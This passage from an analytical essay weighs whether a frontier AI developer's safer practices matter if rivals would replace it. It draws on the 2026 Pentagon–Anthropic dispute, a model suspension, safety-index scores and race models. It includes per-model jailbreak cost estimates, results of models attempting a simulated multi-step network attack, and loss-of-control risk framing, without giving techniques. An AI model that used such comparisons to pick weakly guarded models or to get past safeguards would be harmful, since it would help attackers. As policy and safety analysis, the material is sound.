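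Customers need a working product quickly, so they will mostly go to companies that already sell one. Researchers can join a rival or start a new company, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Computing capacity is easy to reuse. If a developer rents its chips from a cloud company and then closes, the cloud company has a strong incentive to rent them to somebody else. Investment is harder to predict, because investors might back a rival or decide the industry is riskier than they had thought.

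A position at the frontier is different because nobody can divide it. If the leading developer closes, the company in second place becomes the leader without doing anything and may feel less pressure to hurry. The top two developers may barely change their plans if the one in third place closes.

Whether a developer's customers, researchers or chips matter most depends on the risk pathway. Customers matter for misuse because their new supplier's safeguards will apply to them. Researchers and chips matter more for loss of control because they help determine who trains the next powerful model. A single figure for how much of the company's place would be filled can hide these differences.

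### The diversion ratio

When two companies want to merge, a competition authority assesses how closely they compete by asking how many of one company's customers would switch to the other. Economists measure this with the diversion ratio, which is the share of one supplier's lost customers who go to a particular rival. If a café loses 100 customers and 60 of them go to the café next door, the diversion ratio to that café is 60%.

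If analysts don't know customers' second choices, they can start by assuming that customers spread themselves across the remaining suppliers in proportion to market share:

diversion from A to B = B's share / (100% − A's share)

Suppose four suppliers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, and the one with 30% closes. The other three have the remaining 70%.

| Remaining supplier | Market share before | Share of the closed supplier's customers |
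|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 40/70 = 57% |
| Third | 20% | 20/70 = 29% |
| Fourth | 10% | 10/70 = 14% |

This calculation assumes that every customer finds a new supplier. If 10% of them stop using the product instead, the ratios fall to about 51%, 26% and 13%. These add up to 90%, so the filled share for customers is 0.9. The ratios also give the mix of companies in the replacement.

The proportional assumption fails when some customers see two products as close substitutes. Suppose half of the second supplier's customers are programmers, and only the fourth supplier's product also suits them. All the programmers go there, and the remaining customers divide proportionally. The fourth supplier then receives 57% of the second's customers (50% plus half of 14%), the first receives 29%, and the third receives 14%. The smallest company is now the main replacement, even though the suppliers'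 market shares are the same as before.

Merger analysts usually look at which customers would leave after a small price rise, and these tend to be the customers least attached to the product. If a developer closed, its loyal customers would have to leave too, and their second choices may be different. Rivals may also lack the chips to serve everyone who switches to them.

People who want to misuse a model have a reason to choose the most capable one whose safeguards they can defeat, and they can do that before any developer closes. FAR.AI's jailbreak tests are therefore a better guide than market shares to which model they would use.

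Market shares for AI also vary with what analysts count. A company can lead in users and trail in revenue, and some published estimates come from companies that sell AI or invest in it. Independent reporting gives a clear share for one market, the US military's classified systems. Claude was the only model available there until February 2026, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

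Anthropic therefore had 100% of that market and its rivals had none, so the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. A developer with an entire market can still have replacements, but we have to find them by looking at who could enter it.

### Candidates in late 2026

The strongest candidates to replace a developer are companies that already train models near the frontier. If Anthropic left, the first to consider would be OpenAI and Google, followed by xAI and Meta. If OpenAI left, Anthropic would take its place on that list, so a high-rated developer could well replace a low-rated one.

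Amazon and Microsoft are slightly different candidates. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* notes that they build models and also provide the computing capacity to run them. A customer could move to Amazon's cloud and use another company's model there. The replacement would then be two companies, and the customer's protection would depend on both.

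Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to the possible replacements. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all publish them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has estimated that open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier. If that gap held, the best open-weight models would overtake a leading developer's models about four months into a six-month pause in its releases.

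A four-month lag matters little to a customer who needs help with routine office work, but it matters a lot to one who needs the best available hacking skills. Some customers will also accept a weaker model to avoid restrictions, as Hugging Face did when it turned to Z.ai's GLM 5.2.

Makers of open-weight models can take over a developer's customers without having enough chips to serve them all, because customers can run the models themselves or pay any hosting company to do it. This makes a high filled share more plausible for work that these models can do well enough.

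### Who replaced Claude at the Pentagon

The US military's break with Anthropic in 2026 is a well-documented case of a buyer replacing a frontier developer. Axios's *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that Anthropic had signed a contract with the Pentagon the previous summer, worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon then demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his department six months to stop using Claude, and the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

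Before the break, it wasn't clear who would replace Claude. An official conceded to Axios that replacing it quickly would be difficult because rivals were "just behind" in specialised government uses. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that officials said they were confident OpenAI and Google would accept the terms, but that people familiar with the talks said this was less certain.

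Rivals agreed to terms fairly quickly, though the terms differed:

| Company | When it agreed | Reported conditions for classified work |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | By 23 February | "All lawful use" |
| OpenAI | 27 February | "All lawful purposes", with stated limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions; OpenAI runs the safeguards |
| Google | Late April | "All lawful use"; Google reportedly adjusts its safety settings at the government's request |

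The evidence for these conditions is uneven. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is the company's own account and claims that the deal has more guardrails than Anthropic's earlier contract. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) One of OpenAI's stated limits is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract language it quotes rules out independent control of such weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

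OpenAI argues that its other terms close this gap. It provides its models only through the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device. On 2 March it also announced new wording against deliberate domestic surveillance, including surveillance using personal data bought from companies. Outsiders can read the quoted clauses but can't check how the system works in classified use.

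Google's conditions are less certain. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) says they are reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* says that Google has never confirmed the terms of its Pentagon work, and traces the reported wording to a single anonymous source.

The replacement argument also influenced the companies that would step in. When Google's employees objected to its deal, the company could answer that it was hardly the only one to agree, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. Each company that accepts such terms makes this defence easier for the next. The filled share depends partly on what companies believe about one another, so a developer that says "someone else will do it" may help make that true.

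The War Department eventually listed eight companies with agreements for its classified networks: SpaceX (xAI's parent company), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Not all of them were ready replacements. Reflection, for example, had not yet released a model, according to TechSpot.

#### How long the handover took

The Pentagon took longer to change systems than to sign contracts. In September, its technology chief, Emil Michael, estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. He also claimed that work on Maven, the military's main intelligence platform, had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

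MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a republished BBC story from October, quotes the Pentagon as saying it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people familiar with the work told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before, and that it was part of Maven. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, said the delay showed that these systems "are not just plug and play".

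The replacements' quality is also disputed. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir, which runs Maven, said the change had not disrupted operations. Michael was defending his own department's decision and Palantir was describing its own product, so neither is neutral. Staff and contractors had earlier told Reuters they considered Claude superior and were reluctant to give it up, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*.

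If the department's statement is right, other suppliers had replaced Claude about seven months after Hegseth's order. None of these reports describes a large part of the work as ending, so a filled share close to 1 is a reasonable assumption for this contract. But the military kept using Claude while it prepared the alternatives, so this case doesn't show what would have happened if Claude had disappeared overnight in February.

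#### What counts as replacement

Some of the rivals' new work would have happened anyway. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for unclassified work, in August 2026. But officials had said in December 2025 that both would join, along with Claude, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Their arrival is therefore not evidence that they replaced Claude there. They may have picked up work that Claude would have done, but counting all their users would not show how much.

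GenAI.mil also provides a rough check on the proportional assumption. Gemini was the only one of these models on the portal until August. Someone who estimated market shares from the portal would have predicted that all of Claude's classified work would go to Google, but the two replacements Michael singled out on Maven were ChatGPT and Grok. Willingness to accept the terms and access to classified networks mattered more than existing use.

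The break may also have made it easier for new suppliers to enter. According to Republic World, newer AI companies said the military had cut the time it took to bring them onto its secret and top-secret systems from 18 months or more to less than three months. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. The filled share doesn't count any extra work that rivals could do because the Pentagon had made it easier to enter.

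Anthropic lost more than the contract it refused to change, because the supply chain designation also threatened its work with the Pentagon's contractors. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a California judge sided with Anthropic against the government's broader restrictions in August, while an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude in September. The appeals court attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a specific contract term, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Anthropic had challenged that ruling by mid-November, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes. A developer that quietly turned down one contract would probably lose much less.

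### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a US government directive led Anthropic to remove all users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government was concerned about a possible jailbreak. Anthropic restored customers' access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after about 18 days, with extra guardrails that blocked some cybersecurity requests and passed them to a less capable Claude model.

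This looks like a natural experiment in losing a frontier model rather than a whole developer, because only certain models became unavailable and Anthropic stayed open. Vercel, which gives software developers access to many AI models, told its customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that they could still use other Anthropic models. For many of them, the simplest substitute would have been an older Claude model, which they could use without changing supplier.

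Suppose 60% of Fable 5's users switched to another Claude model during the suspension, 30% went to rivals and 10% waited. These figures are invented, and neither company's notice reports how many users went where. Rivals would have gained only 30% of the users, but they could take over more of Anthropic's work if the whole company closed, because the 60% who had stayed with Anthropic would then need another supplier too. To learn anything about a closure from the suspension, we would need to know which supplier outside Anthropic those users would choose.

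When Anthropic objected to the directive, it also argued that the ability shown in the reported jailbreak was already widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If so, removing Fable 5 would not have taken that ability away from attackers. But Anthropic was trying to get its product back, and its claim covered one reported jailbreak, not everything Fable 5 could do.

The suspension and the Pentagon dispute both left Anthropic in business. Its researchers had little reason to look for new jobs, and its computing capacity did not pass to a rival. Customers who expected Fable 5 to return could wait, and rivals had no reason to build data centres for demand that might disappear within weeks. A permanent closure would change all of this. Rivals might lack the capacity to do some of the work at first, but they could take on more of it as they hired the staff and rented the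 chips.

Short episodes can therefore understate how much rivals would eventually take over, because rivals have little time to expand. They can also make replacement look too easy, because the missing developer is still training models, publishing research and putting pressure on its competitors.

### Would a world without Anthropic have had another Anthropic?

The founding is the hardest of the four events to study because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. People who worry about AI risk have argued about it at length anyway.

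Anthropic's defenders argue that it mostly redirected money and talent that would have gone into AI anyway. Investors wanted to fund research and researchers wanted paid work doing it, so without Anthropic both would have gone to OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or another company. On this view, others would have filled most of Anthropic's place, and its effect was on how its part of the industry behaved. Some defenders add that the other companies would have spent less on safety research and lobbied harder against regulation.

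Critics reply that if Anthropic had not been founded, there might have been no equally capable company in its place. Its founders included people who were largely responsible for OpenAI's early success in making its GPT models larger and better. Few others had that experience, so investors such as Amazon might have had no comparable company to back. The money that went to Anthropic might not have gone into frontier AI at all.

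One obvious objection is that another start-up could have hired experienced people from the leading companies, as xAI and Inflection, an AI start-up founded in 2022, later set out to do. Critics suggest in reply that Anthropic's split from OpenAI intensified the race, and that this helped newer companies attract investment so quickly. Defenders think the release of ChatGPT would have set off much the same rush without Anthropic.

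This disagreement is partly about whether money or the founders' expertise was the scarce resource. If it was money, investors could have funded someone else, and the filled share would be high. If it was expertise, the filled share depends on what the founders would have done instead. If they had stayed at OpenAI, their work would have continued there, and OpenAI would have been the main replacement. The critics' argument for a low filled share is therefore stronger if the founders would have left frontier research, or would have achieved less inside OpenAI than they did with their own company and investors.

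The number of competitors also matters, even if the total amount of work stays the same, and the filled share doesn't measure its effects. If three equally matched companies are racing, each has a one in three chance of winning. With two, each has a one in two chance. A company that is more likely to win has more reason to care whether the technology it builds is safe, and two companies can reach an agreement more easily than three. But merging the same people and chips into fewer companies could make each company more powerful and harder for a government to restrain.

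The Pentagon found other suppliers in 2026 because several companies had already built models that were good enough. This makes it more plausible that other companies would supply most of what Anthropic withheld if it refused a contract today. But it is little evidence of whether those companies would have been equally capable, or would have existed at all, if Anthropic had not been founded in 2021.

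The filled share should therefore go into the formula as a stated assumption, with a low and a high value for the event in question, because the choice can decide the answer. In the earlier invented example, the break-even filled share was two thirds, so a defender who assumes 90% and a critic who assumes 50% would reach opposite conclusions even if they agreed on every safety rating.

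## Setting the replacement's level of practice

Anthropic's practice gap on the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index ranges from a few tenths of a point to more than two points, depending on the choice of baseline. That choice affects the gap far more than a dispute over any single grade would.

### Nearest, weighted and average baselines

| Baseline for Anthropic | Baseline score | Practice gap |
|---|---|---|
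| OpenAI alone | 2.28 | 0.38 |
| Mean of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2.145 | 0.52 |
| Weighted mean of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI (invented weights) | 1.87 | 0.79 |
| Mean of all eight other companies | 1.10 | 1.56 |
| xAI alone | 0.65 | 2.01 |

The weights come from diversion ratios. Suppose Anthropic closes and 45% of its customers go to OpenAI, 27% to Google and 18% to xAI, while 10% stop using such models. Dividing each ratio by 0.9, the share of customers who switch to another developer, gives weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. The baseline is then (0.5 × 2.28) + (0.3 × 2.01) + (0.2 × 0.65) = 1.87.

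Without the division, the baseline would be 1.69 and the gap 0.97. That would treat the work that disappears as if a company scoring zero had taken it over, but the formula already accounts for that work through the filled share.

If a developer closed, several companies would pick up its work, so a weighted mean of their levels of practice is a suitable way to set the replacement's level. Moving ten percentage points of weight from OpenAI to xAI widens the gap between the developer and its replacement by 0.16.

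For a six-month slowdown, the mean of OpenAI and Google is a better guide, since the companies closest behind would probably take the lead. For a refused contract, the companies that accept the terms set the baseline. For example, if ChatGPT and Grok had split Claude's work on Maven equally, the gap would have been about 1.2.

The mean score of the other eight developers suits none of these events, because it gives Mistral as much weight as OpenAI. It also makes the replacement argument too easy to make, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each score above the mean of their eight competitors, and each could claim that its replacement would be less careful. The mean might be a rough guess for a world in which Anthropic was never founded, but if its founders would have stayed at OpenAI, OpenAI's score alone is the better baseline.

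The same method gives xAI a gap of −0.70 against the mean of the others, so an average replacement would be more careful than xAI. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replaced it in equal parts, the gap would be −1.67. But some people may choose Grok because its safeguards are weak, and they might move to an open-weight model instead. Against DeepSeek alone, xAI's gap is +0.18.

We can apply the same weights to the evidence for each risk pathway. On SaferAI's scores for written commitments, the mix of 50% OpenAI, 30% Google and 20% xAI trails Anthropic by about 13 points on theft and 4 on misuse, but leads it by about 8 on loss of control. That lead only reflects how the companies describe unfinished research, but it shows that a positive overall gap may not hold on every pathway. Customer weights are also a poor fit for loss of control because that risk depends more on who gets the researchers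 and chips.

### The legal floor

The law limits how careless a replacement can be. Three American states have passed similar laws on frontier AI, and the European Union has a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose models.

| Rules | Start date | Main companies covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models and serious incidents |
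| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | The same revenue threshold | Publish and follow a framework; file disclosures; report incidents |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | The same revenue threshold | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Act duties behind it have applied since August 2025 | Companies that sign it | Define measurable levels of risk; report to regulators |

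SB 53 took effect first, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large developer's framework must cover its capability thresholds, its protections, its use of outside assessors and its security for unreleased models. The developer must explain any material change to the framework within 30 days. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

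SB 53 doesn't specify how strong protections must be or how much risk is acceptable. It also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so it may require less for military work like that covered by the contract Anthropic lost.

New York's law similarly requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks (Davis Polk, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, lawmakers cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones.

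Developers in Illinois will have 72 hours to report critical incidents (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers operate in all of them. The audits are the main addition, but they check whether a company complied with its own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights explains in *Show Your Work* (2026). A company with a vague framework may therefore pass easily.

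The EU code goes further on thresholds. A provision quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, requires companies to define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that companies send information to regulators under the European rules, whereas California requires them to publish it.

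Such a floor would probably narrow the gap only slightly. xAI's framework received a D. If the laws led Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai to publish frameworks as good as xAI's, DeepSeek and Mistral would each gain at most 0.17 points overall, and the other two at most 0.05. Anthropic's gap against the mean of its eight competitors would then fall from 1.56 to about 1.50. The reduction may be even smaller, because the revenue threshold could exempt some of the four from most duties.

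xAI already has a framework, so the more useful test is what would happen if the law made it much better. Based on letter grades, xAI trails Anthropic by about 2.1 points overall. If regulation somehow raised xAI to Anthropic's level in safety frameworks, governance and information sharing, the gap would still be about 0.9 points. The remainder comes from risk assessment, current harms and existential safety, where grades depend more on what a company does. The present laws require much less than that, so they probably remove only a small part of the gap.

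Audits and penalties for false statements may do more to improve the evidence about developers' practices. If an auditor confirms that xAI follows its framework, outsiders can rely more on the commitments in it, even if xAI commits to little.

### Whether a careful developer improves its rivals

These scores all describe companies that already compete with Anthropic. Their practices might be different without it, so the baseline is much harder to set than it appears from the arithmetic.

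Anthropic's supporters say that it improves its rivals by example. In Dubach's summary of the argument (*Two Anthropics*, 2026), Anthropic publishes its practices, rivals see that they work, and the industry copies them. The best evidence is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Williams and Freund say that many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's.

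But shared regulatory pressure could also have produced similar documents, as Dubach points out. METR's history gives this explanation some support. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. METR's first review, that August, covered three policies, and by December 2025 there were twelve. METR also says it introduced the idea in 2023, so another company might have tried it if Anthropic had not existed.

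OpenAI published its framework five months before the Seoul promise, so the promise can't explain it, though OpenAI may have expected regulation. Google published its framework in the same month as the summit, so either Anthropic's example or the promise could explain it. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not publish a framework despite Anthropic's example, and Mistral and Z.ai did not publish one even after making the Seoul promise.

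The two explanations also overlap. Williams and Freund note that companies' frameworks became a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. If lawmakers drew on Anthropic's policy when writing those rules, some of the regulatory pressure on its rivals is a result of Anthropic's influence.

Anthropic probably affected when the first few frameworks appeared and what they looked like. There is less evidence that it made its rivals' safeguards stronger. OpenAI's layered defences came only two months after Anthropic's classifiers. Given how long such safeguards take to develop, OpenAI had probably started work before it could see Anthropic's in use.

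If OpenAI's framework would have earned a full letter grade less without Anthropic, OpenAI's overall score would be 0.17 lower, and Anthropic's lead over it would be 0.55 instead of 0.38. This adjustment applies mainly to the scenario where Anthropic never existed. If Anthropic closed today, the existing frameworks and laws would remain, although rivals might let their standards slip later.

A developer's influence can also lower its rivals' standards. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped similar pledges, but this doesn't show that Anthropic caused them to do so. Crediting Anthropic with its rivals' frameworks because they came after its own relies on the same reasoning as blaming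 it for their later retreats.

Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's more effective protections if the cost is comparable. Its practice therefore depends partly on its rivals, and R_D might change if one of them left.

### Whether another competitor makes the race riskier

Critics argue that each additional developer makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this problem. They make five main assumptions:

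- Each of n teams has a random level of capability between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest capability minus safety builds powerful AI first.
- The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

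A larger μ makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when:

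s = μ / (e × n)

The risk of disaster is 1 minus this value, or zero if μ is at least e × n. The next table sets μ and e to 1 and adds the version in which every team knows the others' capabilities.

| Number of teams | Risk when nobody knows any capabilities | Risk when everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 4 | 75% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |

Removing one of three teams lowers the risk by 17 or 8 percentage points, while removing one of five lowers it by 5 or 3. The percentages depend on arbitrary inputs and aren't forecasts.

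The result can reverse when each team knows only its own capability. Only low-capability teams then take risks, and adding teams makes it less likely that a low-capability team will win. With μ at 3 and e at 0.5, removing one of three teams raises the risk from 7.4% to 8.3%.

It also matters which team leaves. When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level depends on how far it is ahead of the second. Suppose e is 1 and three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. The leader is 0.2 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the risk is 80%. If the second team leaves, the lead grows to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. If the third leaves, the risk stays at 80%. If the leader leaves, the new leader is 0.4 ahead and the risk is 60%. But if the third team's capability had been 0.65, the leader's departure would have left two teams almost level and raised the risk to 95%.

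None of these versions of the model tests the developer's own claim, because the teams differ only in capability and all care equally about safety. The model gives some support to the critics' argument about the number of competitors, but it can't be used to predict what happens when an unusually careful competitor leaves.

More recent models have the same limitation. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models identical labs that divide their computing power between research and customers. In his illustrative scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. The probability rises because labs speed up when each has more rivals to beat and counts a smaller share of the danger it creates. Each lab puts 11% of its computing power into capability research when there are two labs and 50% when there are three. Gan takes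 the 75% from another group's scenario, so the direction of the change is more informative than the percentages.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more firms make the race riskier. In its model, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and when there are more firms, more of that pool goes into speed and less into safety. The fixed pool resembles a closure in which rivals take over all of a developer's staff and chips. In Gan's model, by contrast, each lab has its own computing power, which disappears if the lab closes.

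The models differ on how rivals respond to a careful competitor. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, their results imply that rivals should slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. Gan finds that the response depends on the size of the prize for winning. With three labs, if one slows down a little, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is more than three times the value that each surviving lab receives anyway. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

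A developer's position in the race may also matter. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers a two-firm race in which the leader sometimes pauses until safety research or its rival catches up, while the follower always races. A careful company might therefore have more influence as a leader than as a follower, which supports part of Anthropic's reason for staying at the frontier.

To include these effects, the formula needs another term:

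contribution = R_D + I − (f × R_R)

The term I is the change that the developer's presence makes to the risk from its rivals' existing work. It is positive if the developer intensifies the race and negative if it makes rivals more careful. In the earlier invented example, the developer's contribution was −0.2 points. Suppose its rivals' existing work adds 4 points of risk. If the developer makes that work 5% riskier, I is +0.2 and the benefit disappears, while if it makes the work 5% safer, the benefit doubles. The evidence is not precise enough to rule out an effect of that size in either direction.

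### How a replacement changes over time

A company that takes over a developer's work may also change as it grows. For instance, its legal duties can increase, because most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer that earned $300 million in 2026 and $700 million in 2027, after absorbing a rival's customers, would count as large from January 2028. It could serve those customers for up to a year before those duties applied. xAI can't rely on this delay, because the law counts the revenue of affiliated companies, including its parent, SpaceX.

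A replacement might also hire the departing developer's safety staff. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, so experienced researchers could make a large difference there. But if they refused to join, xAI could gain the departing developer's customers but not its safety researchers. As a replacement grows, it also attracts more attention from reviewers, journalists and regulators, which may push it to improve.

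Growth can also put pressure on a developer's safety practices. Dubach argues that Anthropic's commercial scale has increasingly put its safety mission in conflict with revenue and customers. A replacement that grew to a similar size would face similar pressures, and might start with less commitment to safety.

A baseline can go out of date within months. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the index, Meta's score rose from 1.10 to 1.32 and xAI's fell from 1.17 to 0.65. With Anthropic's score held at 2.66, its lead over Meta shrank from 1.56 to 1.34, while its lead over xAI grew from 1.49 to 2.01. That 0.52-point increase is larger than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

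Some of xAI's fall may reflect changes in the index and the evidence behind it, but a forecast has to allow for those changes too. A range of at least half a point either side of the latest score seems reasonable for a lower-rated company, even for a six-month slowdown. OpenAI's score moved by 0.03 over the same period, so a narrower range may be enough if OpenAI is the likely replacement.

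## From a difference in practice to a difference in risk

Suppose three companies receive a B, a C and a D for safety. Their chances of causing a catastrophe could be 1%, 1.1% and 1.2%, or 1%, 5% and 30%. Both sets of numbers fit the grades, because grades only rank companies. Converting a B to 3.0 and a C to 2.0 lets us calculate averages, but it doesn't show that moving from a D to a C reduces risk as much as moving from a C to a B.

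SaferAI's percentages have the same limitation. Stelling and colleagues write that bringing the typical company up to the peer ceiling could make AI substantially safer, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". They don't test that assumption, and we couldn't infer from a correlation alone how much safer AI would become. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* quotes the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as saying of safety frameworks that "real-world evidence of their effectiveness remains limited".

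How much a difference in safety practices changes risk also depends on how several developers' actions combine to cause harm, so the same difference can matter a great deal on one risk pathway and not at all on another.

### Misuse and the weakest available model

People who want to misuse AI can choose which model to attack. FAR.AI points out in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several others. What matters to such a person is the easiest model to break:

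attacker's cost = lowest cost among the models capable enough for the attack

FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of a universal jailbreak show what happens to this minimum when a model disappears.

| Models available | Lowest cost |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| All except Claude Fable 5 | $58 |
| All except Grok 4.5 | $278 |
| Only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,000 |

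If Anthropic withdrew Claude, these attackers would be no better or worse off. This would be true even if every Claude customer moved to Grok, because the attackers can already use Grok themselves. Anthropic has much stronger safeguards than xAI, but on this pathway that difference has almost no bearing on what would happen if Anthropic closed.

Removing Grok raises the lowest cost by only $220, which is unlikely to stop anyone planning a serious attack. Removing Gemini as well raises it much more.

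The capability condition can change this result. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects results from a test in which models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released in February 2026, completed the whole attack in none of their ten attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it twice in ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview six times. A model that can't finish the attack is of little use to someone who needs it to do every step, even if it is easy to jailbreak. However, models got further with more computing power, so a model that scored zero may yet complete the attack.

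The gap in safeguards would matter a great deal for an attack that only Claude and GPT were capable enough to carry out. The lowest cost would be over $14,000, but it would fall to $58 if Anthropic closed and its researchers and chips helped xAI to build an equally capable model with Grok's current safeguards.

This difference may not matter for long, though, because weakly protected models may catch up whether or not Anthropic shuts down. If Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind is right, strong safeguards on the best model give defenders about four months to prepare.

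The minimum also oversimplifies how people behave. Someone acting on impulse may use whichever model is already on their phone, so their usual supplier's safeguards matter. An attacker who tries several models gives security staff more chances to notice them. FAR.AI's cost estimates also don't identify a weakest model in biology, where random search broke none of the models.

### Being first to a dangerous capability

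Loss of control may depend less on the weakest developer than on whichever one first builds a system that could escape human control. If the first such system decides the outcome, the risk is:

risk = sum over all developers of (chance of being first × chance of failure if first)

A developer with a 30% chance of being first and a 10% chance of failing if it is first contributes 3 percentage points of risk. The next table shows what happens if that developer leaves and one other company gains its entire 30% chance of being first.

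| Company with the 30% chance | Chance of failure | Risk contributed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | 10% | 3.0 points | None |
| Slightly less careful replacement | 12% | 3.6 points | +0.6 points |
| Much less careful replacement | 25% | 7.5 points | +4.5 points |

If the two replacements each inherited half, the increase would be 2.55 points. A mix of rivals can therefore represent the replacement here, as it can with customers, but each rival's weight should be its share of the lost chance of being first.

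A difference in safety practices matters more on this pathway when the developer is near the front. Replacing a developer that has a 2% chance of being first with the much less careful company would raise the risk by only 0.3 points. A company far behind the leaders therefore can't justify its work this way, however careful it is.

The developer's departure could also make the race less intense. Suppose this lowers every remaining company's chance of failure by one percentage point. The slightly less careful replacement now fails 11% of the time, which adds 0.3 points to the overall risk instead of 0.6. The other companies, which together have a 70% chance of being first, reduce it by 0.7 points, so the overall risk falls by 0.4 points. With the much less careful replacement, it still rises by 3.5 points. A modest easing of the race can therefore outweigh a small difference in safety practices,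 but a large difference is harder to offset.

The formula assumes that somebody will be first, so the filled share is effectively 1. If the developer's departure delayed that moment or made it less likely, the calculation would have to include that effect. The formula also assumes that the companies arriving second and third add no risk. This would be true if the first company caused a catastrophe or found a way to protect everyone from later systems, but neither is certain.

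### Independent accidents

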